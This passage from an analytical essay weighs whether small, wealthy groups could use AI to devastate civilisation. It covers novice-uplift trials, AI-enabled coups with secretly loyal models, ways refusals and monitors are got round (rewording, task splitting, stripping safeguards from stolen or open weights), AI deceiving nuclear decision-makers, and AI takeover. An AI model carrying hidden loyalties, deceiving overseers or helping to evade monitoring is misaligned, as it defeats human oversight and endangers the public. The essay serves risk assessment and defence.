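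Evidence from the AI companies supports this. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, which 235,000 people used between October 2025 and April 2026, and found that agents were not replacing subject expertise.

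Poor judgement would seriously handicap a destructive project. Aum's leader misread his sect's failures, and a group whose AI agents present weak results as real findings could make the same mistake. The group could guard against this by testing its weapon, but tests take time and may attract attention.

The group could also recruit one or two people with good judgement to direct the agents, which is roughly how Sumner worked. Current evidence supports this arrangement best. The group would still need willing experts, but far fewer than before.

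### Laboratories, materials and premises

AI cannot yet replace the person doing the physical work in a laboratory, but it can tell that person what to do. The best test so far of how much this helps is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its known genetic sequence, without being taught the techniques. Half of them could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time with the safety filters switched off.

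Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6%). That difference is well within what chance would produce. On one task, keeping cells alive in culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though chance could plausibly explain that gap too. Participants with AI tended to get further through each procedure before they got stuck. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

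So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing those tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but AI may not have helped at all. The models also date from mid-2025, which is old for this field.

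The results are very different for work done on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices who used AI answered biology questions relevant to biosecurity 4.16 times as accurately as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets with expert results. The models often did even better alone. The novices therefore contributed little to this kind of work, and a group could leave the questions to the model.

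The two studies suggest that AI supplies knowledge better than it supplies manual skill. But Hong and colleagues studied novices, and a group with large resources need not rely on them. A trained technician already has the manual skill and can spot a wrong answer. The group's difficulty is finding trained people who are willing to help, or hiding the purpose of the work from those who are not. A trial with paid volunteers in a legal laboratory cannot measure either problem, and AI could help with both even if it did not improve novices' manual skill.

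The trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory, so participants did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. A real group would have to do both. It could pay for most of this, but the sellers, landlords and contractors it paid would be outsiders who might ask questions. An AI can write the orders, but it cannot take deliveries or explain a strange smell to the neighbours. Robots could eventually do much of the physical work, but the group would have to buy them too, and a private factory with no staff would probably look odd to visitors.

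### What large resources buy

Wealth would still matter even if anyone could rent a workforce for $10 an hour, because the newest capabilities are expensive at first. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined AI companies' prices between April 2024 and November 2025 with their models' scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year, because the best models were larger and did more computation before answering.

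These trends are compatible. A particular capability gets cheaper every year, while the best one available gets more expensive. A rich group can therefore use each new capability before others can afford it. If a task costs B when it first becomes possible, and its price falls by a factor of r each year, a group with a smaller budget b has to wait

T = ln(B/b) / ln(r)

years. Suppose an AI can do some dangerous piece of work for $10 million. A group with $10,000 could afford it after three years if prices fall tenfold a year, and after about 4.3 years if they fall fivefold. So the rich group's lead is large enough to matter but does not last long. The same calculation implies that rich groups are an early warning for everyone else, since whatever they can do with AI this year, much poorer ones may be able to do a few years later.

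These rates are uncertain. On the programming test, the data were so sparse that they were consistent with anything from a rise in price to a 32-fold annual fall. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of the highest science scores fell about 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. If dangerous capabilities resemble the highest scores, a rich group's lead might be closer to two years. The formula also assumes that a developer will sell the capability to anyone who can pay, but a developer may not sell something obviously dangerous.

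Large resources here include privileged access as well as money. If a developer restricts its best model, a billionaire outside the company may have to wait while the company's own executives use it freely. Gundlach and colleagues warn that rising costs may concentrate access to the best models among a smaller set of wealthy users and organisations. An organisation that builds the models has the greatest advantage, because it has both the model and the chips before anyone else knows the capability exists.

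Compute matters less for work that AI already does cheaply. Thousands of organisations could afford a project on the scale of Sumner's port. They would be limited instead by equipment, materials and willing experts. Money still helps in getting equipment and materials, so a rich group has an advantage over a poor one even when both use the same model.

### When leaders no longer need cooperation

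People at the top of an institution have the best access to AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could let a few of these people, or even one, seize control of a country. The AI they have in mind surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It could replace the soldiers who might mutiny, the officials who carry out a ruler's decisions and the engineers who keep his weapons working, so he would no longer need their support.

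Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him instead of to the law. Someone who develops AI could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it still serves that person after it passes every inspection and goes into wide use, perhaps in the armed forces. Or a small group could get exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan, hack and design weapons faster than the rest of society can respond. They consider a coup of this kind possible even in established democracies, because the usual protections all depend on people who can refuse to take part.

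Only part of this argument applies to destroying the world. A group that wants to kill everyone could in principle manage with less AI than a would-be dictator, because it needs neither an army to defeat the state's forces nor a functioning government to rule for years afterwards. But a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company starts with an institution, legal authority and plausible reasons for what he asks people to do, all of which a sect lacks. The argument applies best to a faction within a state or the leadership of an AI developer, because they could use existing equipment and would need AI mainly to get round colleagues who object.

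Both kinds of plot would require trusting the AI. A leader who replaces his officers with machines also loses the people who could have warned him that the machines were malfunctioning or had aims of their own. This risk might deter cautious plotters. Others might go ahead and lose control of the AI, which would also be dangerous, and a group that wants everyone dead may not care much whether it keeps control.

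Secret loyalties are also harder to create than open ones, because the developer's staff might notice unusual training data and the loyalty would have to survive tests by people looking for it. Today, developers need those staff to train and run the models. As agents take over more of the work inside AI companies, fewer people will be able to notice a secret loyalty or refuse to help create one.

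### Whether AI can refuse in people's place

When AI does work that people might have refused to do, its developer can try to train it to refuse too. AI refusal has some advantages over human refusal. A leader can look for the one chemist in a thousand who will help him, but every copy of a model has had the same training, so none is unusually willing. A model also can't be bribed or threatened through its family, and it can refuse a million users at once.

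But uniformity also makes an AI model's failures much worse. Suppose a project depends on 20 people, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If 20 copies of a model with the same 10% chance of refusing replaced them, and all the copies reacted alike, the project would have a 90% chance of going ahead. Real conspirators don't decide independently either, since leaders choose them for their loyalty, but getting all of them to cooperate is still harder than getting copies of one model to do so.

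To match the 20 people in this example, the model would have to refuse with a probability of about 88%. Developers can probably achieve a higher refusal rate than that on plain requests. But a user who is refused can reword the request and try again with a new copy, which will have no record of the first attempt, whereas a human engineer who turned down a murderous proposal would remember it and might tell someone. If a model refuses 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

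A user can also hide the purpose of the work from the AI. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the operation into small tasks that each seemed harmless. Human staff can be deceived in the same way, but an employee who stays for years can talk with colleagues and become suspicious, while a copy of an AI that exists for one task has much less information to judge from.

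A provider can supply some of the missing memory by comparing requests across conversations and accounts, and it can suspend a customer or call the police. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign by noticing suspicious activity, then closed the accounts and warned the victims. Some of the intrusions had already succeeded, so monitoring was only partly successful against theft, and a similar delay would make it fail completely against a weapon that needs to work only once.

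Anthropic, for example, uses an automated monitor to check every action its own AI agents propose before they carry it out. In August 2026 the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A separate system reviews what the agents have already done and flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person, according to Mint. Few human workplaces have ever been supervised so thoroughly, but machines do nearly all of the supervision, and the company decides what they look for.

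Refusals and monitoring can therefore work reasonably well against customers who rent a model from a careful provider. They give much less protection against the groups that matter most here, because a developer's leaders can order a version that doesn't refuse and exempt their own work from monitoring. Developers and researchers sometimes have legitimate reasons to use less restricted models, as Hong and colleagues did for their trial, so a request for one may not raise suspicion. The leaders would still need employees to train the altered model, grant the access or switch off the monitor, and the remaining safeguard is that those employees could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that nobody should be able to do any of this alone, and that outsiders should check models for hidden loyalties.

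A group that steals a model's parameters can run the model without the provider monitoring it. Because the model learned to refuse requests in training, the group can remove those refusals with more training. A group could also start from an open-weight model, which it wouldn't have to steal, although the best open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. Either way, the group has to pay for chips and for people who know how to use them. Retraining a model takes much less work than creating one, so a handful of specialists might be enough, and they don't need to be told what the finished model is for.

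## Whether such a group could destroy the world, and how far defence can keep up

A group with a tireless, obedient AI workforce could still fail, because people are numerous, widely scattered and good at surviving. Its chances depend on its goal. Ruining civilisation is far harder than killing a million people, and killing everyone is far harder still.

### From mass casualties to extinction

A mass-casualty attack kills thousands or millions of people while most of the world's institutions keep working. Private groups have reached only the bottom of this range. Aum Shinrikyo's worst attack killed 13 people, and al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000. Some research on AI and terrorism concerns only mass-casualty attacks. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, uses historical cases and expert opinion to turn AI models' test results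 into estimates of the risk of an attack.

Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of the world's population, that is about five times the toll of the Second World War, which killed roughly 3% of the people then alive. A group that repeated the attacks of 11 September every day would need about 1,100 years to kill that many people. AI labour could multiply the number of attacks, but the police would notice the pattern long before the total approached 1.2 billion. Realistically, the group would have to start something that spreads or escalates by itself, such as a pandemic or a war between nuclear powers.

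*Securing civilization against catastrophic pandemics*, a 2023 paper by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and three colleagues, describes two ways a pandemic could make society collapse. In one, a slow-acting virus infects most of humanity before it makes many people ill. In the other, people are so afraid of a lethal and contagious disease that essential services break down. Much of the damage would then come from workers staying away from power stations and food warehouses, so the disease could ruin civilisation without being nearly deadly enough to kill everyone.

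Extinction is much harder still. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, estimates in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. He notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. An attack would have to kill about 99.99994% to leave only 5,000. The last survivors would be the hardest to kill, since they would tend to live in remote places, know about the danger and avoid strangers.

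An irrecoverable collapse could happen with many more survivors than that, though nobody knows how many. The 800,000 people in Vermeer's example would be scattered across every continent, and most would never have grown their own food. Vermeer and his colleagues also warn that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. But survivors would inherit tools, books and buildings that their distant ancestors lacked. No historical case settles the matter, and *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on possible causes, finds deep uncertainty throughout the field.

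### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer's team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician looked for a way AI could kill everyone. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering (altering the climate to cause harm).

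The team asked only whether an attempt could succeed, not whether an AI would make one. Their findings about physical limits therefore apply equally to people who use AI as a tool, since a pandemic would be just as deadly whether the AI acted on its own or on human orders.

Nuclear war was judged the least likely of the three to cause extinction. Nine states together have a little over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer argues that even if all exploded, the blasts, radiation and nuclear winter (the cooling that would follow if smoke blocked sunlight) would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to target everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

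This is reassuring about extinction but not about devastation. A small group has no nuclear arsenal, so it would have to get states to use theirs. The RAND team considered AI that deceives the people who decide on a launch, and AI that gains unauthorised control of nuclear systems. According to *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a critique by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, the report treats both as serious risks. If either worked, the group would need only enough skill to misuse weapons that thousands of other people had already built, and AI is already fairly good at hacking and deception.

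The team was less confident about pathogens, and reported that it could neither determine whether they were a likely extinction risk nor rule them out. In his own essay, Vermeer goes further and calls an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat. He sees the main obstacle as the communities that would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, since someone would have to find them and kill them by other means. But a group that failed at that stage could already have killed most of humanity.

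Geoengineering was the only route that the team considered a true extinction threat. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries or longer, and Vermeer writes that enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. But the team found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental", and making enough gas would require chemical manufacturing on an enormous scale. That is a poor choice for a small group today, because factories are expensive and conspicuous, and AI can't yet run them without people.

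The gases would also be detectable. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone had been making a banned ozone-destroying chemical since about 2012, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. So monitoring works, but it took years to detect even ordinary commercial fraud.

RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- It would have to aim at extinction, because none of these scenarios could happen by accident.
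- It would need control over the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or factories.
- It would have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep operating without human maintainers, since it would need to pursue the survivors after society had collapsed.

A small group changes this list considerably, because its members supply the aim themselves and can buy companies, sign contracts and meet inspectors, which an AI would struggle to do by itself. But a group would also find it very difficult to keep the attack going after a collapse. The data centres that ran its AI would lose power, its suppliers would be dead or in hiding, and a few people in a shelter could not search the world for survivors. Until robots can run power plants and supply chains without people, AI seems much more likely to help such a group devastate civilisation than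 cause extinction.

However, Vermeer and colleagues warn that a capable attacker might combine several routes, which could together cause extinction even if each would fall short of it alone. Combining them would take a much larger and more varied project, the kind for which an AI workforce would be most useful.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the RAND team considered only ways to kill everyone directly. People who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. In 1940 the Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, or about one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. If an AI, or a group that commands one, gained control of the world in a similar way, it could then kill everyone at its own pace.

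The objection is right that seizing control is a separate route to extinction, and a group that succeeded would have solved the problem of the isolated survivors. But the comparison makes conquest look too easy, because it leaves out the soldiers who died before the surrender, and because the Dutch faced the army of a large state that could obviously bomb the next city. A small group would have to put several nuclear-armed states in the same position. Readers who commented on the critique wanted a concrete example of a method that RAND had missed. Without one, the critique shows only that RAND's list of routes may be incomplete. That still matters, because the team's hypothesis covered every possible scenario and they examined three.

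### Mirror life, a danger found in advance

Some dangerous technologies may be missing from such lists because scientists have not thought of them yet. Mirror life is a recent addition. Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 against creating mirror bacteria, which do not currently exist, and released a 299-page technical report with the warning.

Many of life's molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things almost always use only one. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that enzymes and important parts of the immune system recognise molecules by their shape, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium or be able to destroy it. According to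 Common Dreams, scientists feared that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

If they are right, isolation would protect people less than in an ordinary pandemic, because the organism could also damage the crops and ecosystems that survivors depend on. RAND's main reason for doubting extinction by disease might then not apply. But the biology is uncertain. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language overview, British scientific advisers pointed out that a reversed structure could help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. The bacterium would also start with fewer nutrients it could use.

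The warning is more credible because several of the scientists who gave it had regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working on a mirror cell before she changed direction. Two of the signatories estimate in Think Global Health that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. That would take major scientific advances and a lot of money, so no small group could do it now. AI that made good research decisions could shorten that time and reduce the number of scientists a group would need.

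In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, Szilard cannot explain the danger without spreading the recipe. The mirror-life scientists had an easier choice because no recipe existed yet. Other laboratories were already working towards one, and a warning could persuade them to stop when silence would not have. Chemists can also keep making mirror molecules for medicines, because the danger comes from a complete organism that can reproduce.

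Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that mirror life is proving harder to prevent than the near-unanimity among scientists would suggest. A warning persuades people who do not want to cause a disaster, but it does not deter someone who does, and that person can learn from it where to look.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

AI will help defenders as well as attackers. The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, relative to what a defender must spend to stop the attack. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome a defence that costs $1 million, the balance favours the defender at that level of spending. The ratio can differ at other levels, so an attacker might need more or less than $6 million to overcome a $2 million defence.

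In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the balance changes when both sides spend more. Their analysis suits AI well, because AI often lets both sides do more of what they already do. In their example, a defender builds a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can go round it, so doubling the spending to finish the wall much more than doubles the protection.

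Their model of hacking makes the idea precise. A piece of software has N flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and the defender repairs every flaw he finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe measure effort in units that would each be expected to find one flaw. If the attacker spends A units and the defender spends D, and neither exceeds N, the expected number of flaws the attacker can use is

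S = A × (1 − D/N).

If the defender has found D of the N flaws, it has missed a share 1 − D/N of the A flaws the attacker finds. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10 flaws and both sides always make the same effort.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
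| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

At low effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra searching gives the attacker more to use. Beyond 5 units of effort, the defender has repaired so many flaws that more and more of the attacker's discoveries are useless. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps where an invader can concentrate its forces, but a large enough army can hold the whole front.

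In the model, nobody adds new flaws during the search. Real software changes all the time, so defenders reach the bottom of the table only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they may find mostly the same flaws, which favours the defender, who can repair them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that the short-term effect of automation is ambiguous, but that automation decisively favours defence if tools become able to find a large majority of the flaws.

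More investment by both sides doesn't always end up helping defenders. It does so only if full protection at any one point stops the attack there and defenders can provide full protection everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping one missile and each side fires ten, one missile gets through on average. If each side fires a hundred, ten get through. Growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors that don't get in one another's way.

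They leave attacks with pathogens to future research, so their results cannot settle the most important case, but their conditions suggest what to look for. A vaccine protects against one disease, and an attacker could choose another, whereas clean indoor air protects against many airborne diseases at once. Defenders could therefore cover places instead of trying to predict every pathogen. The number of buildings is very large but finite, so saturation is at least imaginable.

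Even if defence wins eventually, the world must first get through the stage at which extra investment helps attackers. For ordinary crime, a bad decade followed by a safe century might be worth accepting, but a weapon that destroys civilisation needs to succeed only once during that decade. So the speed of the transition and the order in which attackers and defenders get new tools could matter more than the long-run balance.

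### The case for defence

Defenders start with far more resources. Governments spend more than $2 trillion a year on their armed forces, which no sect or private fortune could match for long. Governments can also hire openly, buy equipment without a cover story and tell one another what works. A secret group gives up all of these advantages, and AI restores only some of them.

Defenders can get better AI too. A developer can let hospitals, software companies and governments use a new model before it goes on sale. If they use this lead to repair software or improve disease detection, the weaknesses that attackers could have exploited may be gone by the time attackers get the same capability.

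This advantage disappears when the plotters control the best model, because they could then decide what the defenders get. The resources argument therefore applies best to sects and criminal organisations, and least to the leaders of institutions.

More money also helps only if defenders spend it on the right things. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt warned that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to start a new pandemic single-handedly. His plan is to delay the spread of the most dangerous capabilities, build systems that reliably detect a threat, and prevent nearly all infections when one arrives.

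Detection would include routine genetic sequencing, for instance of sewage, to find unfamiliar pathogens before many people are ill. Defence would include good protective equipment for the workers who supply food, water and electricity, and ways of cleaning indoor air. These measures would also help against natural pandemics, so governments would benefit from the spending even if nobody ever attempted an attack.

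Protecting essential workers is especially important because if they can keep power stations and food deliveries going, other people can stay at home until the outbreak ends. A terrible pandemic might then cause mass casualties without devastating civilisation. Defenders can protect these workers without knowing who the attackers are.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued for a broader version that he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposes speeding up technologies that protect more than they threaten, including resilient infrastructure, protection from disease, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. He prefers this to relying on a powerful central authority because a strong defence protects people without anyone deciding who is dangerous.

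If Buterin is right, defence could reduce the need for preventive policing and the risk of international conflict that might come with it. But he does not think defence will necessarily be enough. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if they needed time to prepare. That ability would itself be a powerful form of enforcement.

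RAND's more recent exercises on advanced AI lead to a similar mixture of proposals. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, along with more intelligence work and monitoring of who is acquiring dangerous capabilities. Detecting a disease is less intrusive than detecting a plotter, but it happens only after the attack.

### Gaps and delays

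Outspending an attacker doesn't guarantee safety, because the attacker can choose the place, time and method, while defenders have to prepare for all the plausible ones. In the illustration above, suppose the attacker finds 2 of the 10 flaws and needs only one that still works. If the defender outspends the attacker four to one and repairs 8, the attacker still has 0.4 usable flaws on average, which is a good chance for someone trying to do enormous damage. To reduce that average to 0.01, the defender has to find and repair 99.5% of all the flaws.

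Poor places tend to have the least protection. A rich country can fit air filters in its hospitals and replace old software, while a poor one may do neither. A pandemic that starts in an unprotected city also threatens protected ones. Each government has a reason to spend too little on protection, because much of the benefit goes to foreigners and voters rarely reward politicians for a disaster that did not happen.

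Contagious disease is easier to defend against than software attacks in one respect, because air filters and protective equipment can stop an epidemic without protecting everyone perfectly. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, an outbreak shrinks once defences prevent more than 1 − 1/R of those infections, which is 75% for R = 4. But that threshold applies to the average across a population, and the disease can keep spreading in crowded places where defences prevent a much smaller share.

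Timing is a bigger problem. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast, but most of the world's population still waited longer for a dose. Esvelt and his co-authors argue in their 2023 paper that fast vaccines and ordinary N95 masks would "reliably fail" against the two kinds of pandemic they describe. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine or a better mask, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

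Defenders have to install much of their protection before anyone attacks, and a wealthy group shortens the time they have. If the group can afford a dangerous capability three years before most others can, defences timed for widespread access will be three years late. Once it has a weapon, the group can also wait until attention and budgets move elsewhere, while defenders have to keep their equipment working all the time.

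Attackers who aim for extinction lose this advantage, because they have to reach every community that could survive, while the defenders need only one to hold out. If ten shelters each had an independent 50% chance of surviving, the chance that all of them failed would be about 0.1%. Real shelters might share a weakness, such as dependence on the same supplies, which would make that chance much higher. Still, stocking a few remote refuges costs far less than protecting every city.

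Defence therefore seems strongest against extinction and weakest against a single mass-casualty attack, with devastation in between. This is fortunate, but it does little for people outside a refuge. And if the survivors are too few or too scattered to recover, preventing extinction does not save the world in the sense used here.

### Whether loss of control is the likelier disaster

Even someone convinced that a small group could devastate civilisation might worry more about AI disempowering humanity, which means AI systems taking control of the future away from people, whether or not anyone is killed. In 2022 Christiano judged this much more likely than people destroying themselves with physical technology. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry both about people weaponising AI and about people losing control of it, but that does not show how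 much attention each deserves.

Much of the evidence about physical technology supports Christiano's ranking. Killing everyone with nuclear weapons or disease is very hard, and few people would want to. People could lose control of AI without anyone intending to kill, because companies and governments have ordinary reasons to build more capable systems and give them more responsibility. Unlike a group using a pathogen, an AI that took over would not have to kill isolated survivors quickly. The Existential Risk Observatory similarly argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than causing extinction.

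However, the comparison is less clear than it looks, because permanent disempowerment is easier to bring about than self-destruction. People can be permanently disempowered while nearly all of them are alive, whereas self-destruction implies enormous loss of life or an irreversible collapse. Comparing disempowerment with civilisational devastation would be fairer to those worried about small groups, and would probably narrow the gap.

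The ranking also doesn't show how large the smaller danger is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that loss of control had a 10% chance this century and destruction by a small group had a 1% chance. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is still equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. Vermeer writes that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, a range that includes both negligible and serious risks.

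Progress on alignment could also make misuse the greater danger, because it would make loss of control less likely without preventing misuse. Someone who agreed with Christiano in 2022 could therefore later worry more about misuse without contradicting themselves.

AI also weakens the distinction between the two dangers. By doing the research, AI may bring forward physical technologies such as engineered pathogens, and an AI takeover might use them. A group that removes a model's safeguards and orders it to pursue mass killing could lose control of it partway through. The group would then have caused both disasters, and stopping its members or catching them afterwards might not stop the AI.

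## How many would try, and how reliable prevention must be

The danger from small groups depends on how many would try to destroy the world, as well as on what they could do. Researchers have written much more about weapons than about the people who might want to use them, as the philosopher Émile Torres complained in *Agential Risks* (2016). Torres imagines two worlds. One is full of weapons that could wipe out everyone there, but its inhabitants almost never fight. The other has only one such weapon, but its inhabitants are warlike. Someone who counted only the weapons would wrongly conclude that the first world is more dangerous.

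### Who would want to

Torres asks what sort of person would press a button that killed everyone on Earth. Such a person would have to want both to die and to have everyone else die. That excludes most violent people and organisations in history. Governments generally want to survive, and so do political terrorists. A suicide bomber dies for a people or a cause that he expects to outlive him.

An irrecoverable collapse could appeal to more people than extinction, because someone can want to end civilisation and still hope to live through it. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Many dangerous people ultimately want only one of these.

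Apocalyptic sects have come close to wanting human extinction, but as of 2016 Torres had found no notable sect that wanted both its own death and everyone else's. In 1997, 39 members of the American sect Heaven's Gate killed themselves, believing they would then board a spacecraft following a comet. They did not try to kill the rest of humanity. Aum Shinrikyo wanted a world war, but its members expected to survive it.

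Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, describe three kinds of belief that could lead a group to attempt extinction or collapse:

- Some people think that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. Most of them are content to wait for God or fate to do it, and only those who think they must do it themselves are dangerous.
- Some radical environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. In 1989 an item in the *Earth First! Journal* asked for research on a virus that would kill only humans.
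- Negative utilitarians think that morality is about reducing suffering. In its most extreme form, this view implies that killing everyone would be a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any violent group adopt it.

Beliefs like these are weak evidence of what people would do, because writing a manifesto is much easier than building a weapon. Pressing Torres's button is also much easier. Torres may be right that the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed it, but that would take only a moment of hatred. A weapons project requires hatred that lasts for years, during which a would-be killer may change his mind or fall out with his friends. If AI did most of the work, the project would be more like pressing the button, because it would require less sustained hatred.

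Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity, but they are reassured by how hard this would be for one person. A group could do more, but nearly all its members would have to share that goal, and few ideologies could produce such agreement. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term, though they name AI among the technologies that might make it considerably easier. If AI can replace the other members of the group, much of this reassurance disappears, because a rich person with a private delusion would not need to persuade anyone else to share it.

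### Whether ability and motive would meet

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that few people have had both the ability and the wish to kill on a huge scale. Someone who could make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and "a lot to lose". A disturbed loner may want to kill as many people as possible but lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will give the expert's ability to loners who don't have the expert's reasons for restraint.

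There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who hated modern technology, sent bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly two decades. Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence, seems to have been behind the American anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei argues that such cases become famous because they are so unusual.

He also considers evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict his claim. He answers that if attacks are difficult, nearly everyone who succeeds will be capable, even if capable people are less likely than others to want to attack. This is sound, but it also means a list of successful attackers cannot confirm his claim. Crimes that need little skill are better evidence, and he gives school shootings as an example of what less capable people do when nothing prevents them.

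Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use a weapon may choose not to. Disease may not appeal to a disturbed killer, because it could infect him, he couldn't choose its victims, and it has little to do with the military fantasies many such people have. He may also lack the patience for a project that takes months. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as AI makes one widely possible. But he calls the lack of motive "very flimsy protection", because the motive has to arise only once.

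Amodei's argument needs some changes to apply to a small group with large resources. AI can give a loner knowledge but not a laboratory. A rich group can already pay for a laboratory, so AI could remove its main obstacle, the shortage of willing experts. But this matters only if someone with that much money wants to destroy the world. Amodei's reasoning about virologists suggests that few do, because a billionaire or the head of an AI company has even more to lose than a virologist, and AI does not change that.

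However, having a lot to lose deters people only while they expect to keep it. A leader who faces defeat, arrest or death may have no future to protect but still control a great deal. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry and infrastructure. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked to obstruct the order, and officials and officers left much of it undone. AI systems loyal to Hitler might have carried it out in full.

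A group can also be rich because of its beliefs. Aum's leader preached an apocalypse, and followers who believed him gave the sect their savings. Impatience is less of an obstacle for organised groups than for loners. Amodei points to the long preparations of the September 11 hijackers, and Aum kept trying for years after its first failures. Wealth probably makes people much less likely to want the end of the world, but a wealthy group could still want it.

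### Destroying the world by mistake

A group could also destroy the world without wanting to. A blackmailer who threatens to end civilisation wants the ransom and would lose everything by carrying out the threat, so the threat is hard to believe. He can make it more credible by proving that he has the weapon, or by setting it to go off unless he intervenes, but both make an accident more likely. A faction that builds such a weapon only to deter an invasion takes the same risk.

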